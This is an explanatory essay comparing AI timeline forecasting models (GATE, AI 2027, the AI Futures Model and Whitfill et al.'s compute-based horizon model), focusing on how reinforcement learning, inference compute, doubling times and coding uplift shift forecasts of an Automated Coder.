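By default, m is 2 and ι can go up to 10^5, so extra inference can be equivalent to at most 10^2.5, or about 316, times more training. The default for automating every task is 10^36.5 operations, which comes from Cotra's biological anchors. The table below uses these settings.

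| Milestone | Training run needed without extra inference | Training run needed with maximum inference |
|---|---|---|
| Automation spreads beyond the first 10% of tasks | 10^30.6 | 10^28.1 |
| Automation of all tasks | 10^36.5 | 10^34 |

If effective training compute grows tenfold a year, using the maximum amount of inference brings both milestones forward by 2.5 years. This gain occurs only once, because the limit on ι is fixed. Epoch AI based the limit on its 2023 study of trade-offs between training and inference compute, so if RL keeps raising the amount of inference that models can use productively, GATE won't account for that growth. Each tenfold increase in the limit would be equivalent to about 3.2 times as much training compute, or half a year of growth at the same rate.

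GATE has no separate term for RL. The paper lists RL from human feedback as one of several training stages but treats training as one continuous process. An operation used for RL therefore counts the same as one used for pretraining, and any extra benefit from RL can only enter the model as software efficiency.

That choice has a surprising consequence. GATE makes software harder to improve as it gets better, and it also sets a maximum, by default 10^4 times the efficiency at the start of 2025. For a given amount of research spending, the growth rate of S is proportional to

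S^(−0.32) × (1 − log S/log S_max)

Suppose RL quickly raises S from 1 to 10. The first factor falls to 0.48 and the second to 0.75, so the same spending improves software only 36% as fast. In GATE, the RL gain would use up one of the four possible tenfold improvements. This guards against extrapolating a brief boost, but it could be too pessimistic if RL opened up a new line of improvement instead of using up an old one. The maximum value of S is highly speculative, and its permitted range runs from 50 to 10^8.

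AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median settings put AGI in 2034. That date also depends on the model's economics, since GATE assumes a planner who invests to maximise people's long-run consumption. According to its documentation, GATE's timelines could be too optimistic because it leaves out data. The documentation also says that a single measure of effective compute can't distinguish methods that achieve existing abilities with less compute from methods that create new abilities. Much of the disagreement among forecasters about RL is over which of these it does.

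The split between training and inference compute depends on definitions. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) notes that GATE assigns about 90% of compute to training in 2024 and 2025, which differs substantially from the allocation in AI 2027, another 2025 forecast. One possible reason is that GATE counts research experiments as training.

### Time horizons in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress that AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The simpler of its two timeline models started from the trend in METR's time horizon. This method can be used without identifying what made AI models better. If RL lets them complete longer tasks, the time horizon rises and the trend includes the gain.

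The forecaster then has to choose how to extend the trend. Growth is exponential if each doubling of the horizon takes the same amount of time. AI 2027 also considered superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. One argument for this is that AI which outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches.

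If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes k times as long as the one before, n doublings take

d × (1 − k^n)/(1 − k)

For example, if d is 5.5 months and k is 0.9, eight doublings take 31 months, compared with 44 at a constant rate. Twenty take 48 months instead of 110, and even infinitely many take only 55. A temporary boost from RL is especially risky in such a model, because a forecaster may take the faster doublings as evidence that k is below 1.

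The model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that could do an AI company's programming far faster than its best engineers. With median settings, the forecast was January 2027 if growth was superexponential and September 2028 if it was exponential. Eli Lifland, a co-author, put his own median at 2030 because he expected the model to contain unknown mistakes.

AI 2027's timeline model let AI speed up software research but mistakenly counted only labour as an input, although researchers need compute for experiments as well. It also assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, without good ideas becoming harder to find.

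AI Futures Project corrected both problems in its December 2025 model. With median settings, the model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the January 2027 figure. About two of those years came from projecting a smaller boost to research from AI. Adding experiment compute to the model accounted for about one year, slower projected growth in compute and staff for another, and new parameter estimates for the last. None of these changes directly concerned RL, so a forecaster who had accounted for RL perfectly in April 2025 could still have been years off.

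### The AI Futures Model and a fading boost

The December model keeps the time horizon but ties it to effective compute instead of the calendar. Effective compute is again C × S, and software efficiency follows

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

R is research effort, which depends on experiment compute, coding labour and how well researchers choose their experiments. AI can contribute to the coding and the choice of experiments. If β is positive, each further percentage gain in efficiency takes more effort. The model calculates the effective compute at which the time horizon would be long enough for an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

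RL affects the group's forecasts mainly through the current doubling time of the horizon. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasts with Lifland, found that his result depended heavily on how he extended the horizon trend. In December 2025, his median for an Automated Coder was late 2029, assuming superexponential growth. With exponential growth and his other settings unchanged, the median was 2034. When he used the doubling time of about four months seen since companies began expanding RL, even exponential growth gave 2030.

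Kokotajlo thought the recent speed-up was probably temporary, because RL couldn't keep growing so fast once it made up most of training compute. He therefore expected progress to return towards its long-run rate and thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

Suppose AI can complete two-hour tasks 80% of the time and an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon would have to double ten times.

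| Doubling time | Months until the target |
|---|---|
| 7 months throughout | 70 |
| 4 months for one more year, then 7 | 61 |
| 5.5 months throughout | 55 |
| 4 months throughout | 40 |

In December, Kokotajlo and Lifland both used a median of 5.5 months. When a critic objected that the model ignored a temporary boost from RL, one of its authors replied that this estimate was deliberately slower than the recent trend. In the example, a constant 5.5 months gives the same date as four months for another 20 months and seven months after that. The reply is reasonable for a target at this distance, but a constant average can't represent a slowdown at a particular time, and it becomes too optimistic for much more distant targets.

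The expected slowdown didn't appear in the next set of results. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time to 4 months and Lifland's to 4.5, after METR revised its tests and newer models stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one, which removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. His median moved to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

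### Other ways to anchor the forecast

By August 2026, the group wanted to rely less on time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. It prefers to use coding uplift instead, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one, which is zero when AI gives no help, grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift is 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder requires an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counted from August 2026, that would put the Automated Coder in May 2028.

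The current uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought selection effects had biased these figures downward. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would add about a year to the calculation. The doubling time is also uncertain. The Anthropic surveys implied about two months, or 3.5 months after correcting for one model well above the long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose a slower rate partly because other researchers thought progress was slower.

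The group's other new method uses revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecasters estimated how much the leading AI company would earn when an Automated Coder arrives, and the method converts that revenue into the capability level required. Their median forecast was that revenue would grow five- to sevenfold a year, below Anthropic's recent tenfold, because they expected a slowdown.

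Kokotajlo found it encouraging that time horizon, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same answer. The update also warns that its authors may have unconsciously chosen parameters to confirm their existing views. Another reason for caution is that all three trends cover the years when companies were expanding RL. If that expansion temporarily sped up progress, all three forecasts would be too early, and their agreement would not reveal the error.

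The August update also came about three months before the loss records from OpenAI and Anthropic. Brendan Halstead, its third author, noted that the model did not properly account for a rumoured "pretraining overhang" that could make progress in 2026 faster than the trend. OpenAI's rapid fall in loss that year fits such an overhang, but it could also be the start of a lasting change.

An overhang would make fading gains from RL harder to detect. Suppose capability rises by 15 points in 2025, 9 from lasting sources and 6 from the rapid expansion of RL. In 2026 it rises by 15 again, with 9 from lasting sources, 2 from RL and 4 from saved-up improvements in pretraining. The yearly gain looks steady, but it will drop to 9 once both boosts end. Forecasters can check for this pattern with the loss records, but not with time horizons, uplift or revenue alone.

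### Time horizons driven by compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, consider what happens if companies can't keep expanding compute at the recent rate. Their model starts from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is experiment compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. F converts effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation resembles the one in the AI Futures Model, except that experiment compute is the only input to research.

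If experiment compute grows steadily, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast (on a logarithmic scale). If training and experiment compute also grow at the same rate as each other, then

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute

γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Since both the time horizon and OpenAI's compute had grown at roughly constant rates for years, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that γ is constant. If growth in compute slows, growth in the time horizon should then slow in proportion.

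They estimate γ at 0.454, so ten times more training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer. For OpenAI, λ/β is estimated at about 0.95. With these values, fourfold yearly growth in R&D compute doubles the horizon every 6.8 months, close to METR's original estimate of seven months. If R&D compute only doubled each year, the horizon would take 13.5 months to double.

Whitfill and colleagues based their main forecast on OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay is longest for distant milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

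They checked γ by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon after adjusting for differences between families and tests, and 95% after also adjusting for how efficiently the models had used their training compute. The largest models still fell slightly below the line. In a version where γ declines with scale, the slowdown delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

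This check provides little evidence about RL, because neither family consists of reasoning models. If better base models gain more from RL, as in hypothesis 2, γ could be higher for reasoning models than for the models tested.

Whitfill and colleagues infer A from the growth in time horizon that training compute doesn't explain, so A includes gains from RL. They leave inference out of their compute figures, so A also includes any gain from longer reasoning. They estimate that A grew 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. Their model assumes that these gains will continue in proportion to experiment compute.

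If RL gave a one-off gain, the resulting forecast error depends on how many years of data the forecaster used. Suppose RL added a single tenfold gain in effective compute, which makes the horizon 2.8 times longer. Removing that gain raises the doubling time from 7 to 8 months in a seven-year record, and from 4 to 5.3 months in a two-year record. The longer record is much less sensitive to a one-off gain, but slower to reflect a lasting change.

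Time horizons have grown faster since 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a model that makes them strictly proportional to compute. Unless growth in R&D compute also sped up, companies must have found a way to improve AI faster without a matching increase in compute. The model is more convincing as a prediction that progress will slow when compute growth slows than as an explanation of the years when RL was expanding.

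Whitfill and colleagues also assume that neither human nor AI labour limits research, which excludes the feedback loop on which much of the AI Futures Model depends. With human researchers included, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. A large contribution from AI labour could change the result much more.

### Counting the same progress twice

Timeline models that fit one overall trend avoid adding RL's gains to a trend that already includes them. They can still double count when they add another source of acceleration, such as AI helping with research.

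The AI Futures Model had a mistake of this kind until August 2026. It estimated the effective compute behind the current growth in time horizon by assuming that humans alone were producing that growth. It then used that estimate in a projection that included help from AI.

Suppose the horizon doubles three times in a year when effective compute grows 12-fold, and compute would have grown only tenfold without AI's help. A forecaster who attributes the three doublings to tenfold growth will predict 3.2 doublings a year when the model applies the actual 12-fold rate. This counts AI's help twice, because it already contributed to the three observed doublings. The August update corrected this error, which had made the forecasts too early.

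### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Some improvements help large models more than small ones, which is a problem for any forecast that multiplies compute by a fixed software gain. Davidson (2026) returned to this problem in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, four days after OpenAI published its loss record. He asked whether AI could keep improving its own software faster and faster while the supply of chips stayed nearly constant.

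In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company also used the new methods to train a model with only 10^25 operations, matching that model with the 2025 methods would take 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of only 2.5 times.

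The 3.3-fold figure is right for a forecast in which training runs keep growing, and the 2.5-fold figure for one in which they stop growing. Using 3.3 in the second case overstates the logarithmic growth rate of software by about 30%.

Davidson accepts the objection but thinks its effect is small in practice. He guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and training compute doesn't grow much in that time. This answer depends on practices that outsiders can't observe, so he asks companies to publish the comparisons needed to check it. The loss records don't contain these comparisons because they show loss by date, not by training compute.

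The same problem could arise with RL. If better base models gain more from RL, a slowdown in pretraining would also reduce later gains from RL, so a timeline model that adds the gains from pretraining and RL separately would predict dates that are too early.

### When rising costs delay a forecast

If each new capability needs much more inference, AI may be able to do a task years before anyone can afford to use it for that task. GATE accounts for this by increasing the runtime compute needed for tasks that are beyond the largest training run. When m is 2, a task that needs ten times more training takes 100 times its minimum runtime compute, and a task at the limit, which needs 316 times more training, takes 100,000 times the minimum. The planner automates such a task only if the benefit is worth the cost.

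The AI Futures Model includes cost in its definition of the Automated Coder, since a company would not prefer AI to its engineers if the AI cost far more. One author explained that if AI could do the work at enormous expense in 2031 and affordably in 2035, the Automated Coder would arrive in 2035. The same author thought that most of the relevant recent progress had not come from greater spending on inference, and would have used a longer doubling time if it had.

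The evidence is a comparison of how GPT-4o and GPT-5 performed with different numbers of tokens. GPT-4o levelled off at a time horizon of about 10 minutes, while GPT-5 exceeded two hours. No practical amount of extra inference would have let GPT-4o match GPT-5. This fits Redwood Research's finding that agents' costs have stayed at about 3% of what a person would charge. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of better pretraining from those of RL, though, and RL may be what lets GPT-5 use the extra tokens.

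In GATE, tasks don't need such large amounts of runtime compute for long. While a task still needs more than its minimum runtime compute, a training run ten times larger cuts the requirement by a factor of 100. If effective training compute grows tenfold a year, a task that first becomes possible at 100,000 times its minimum will reach that minimum 2.5 years later.
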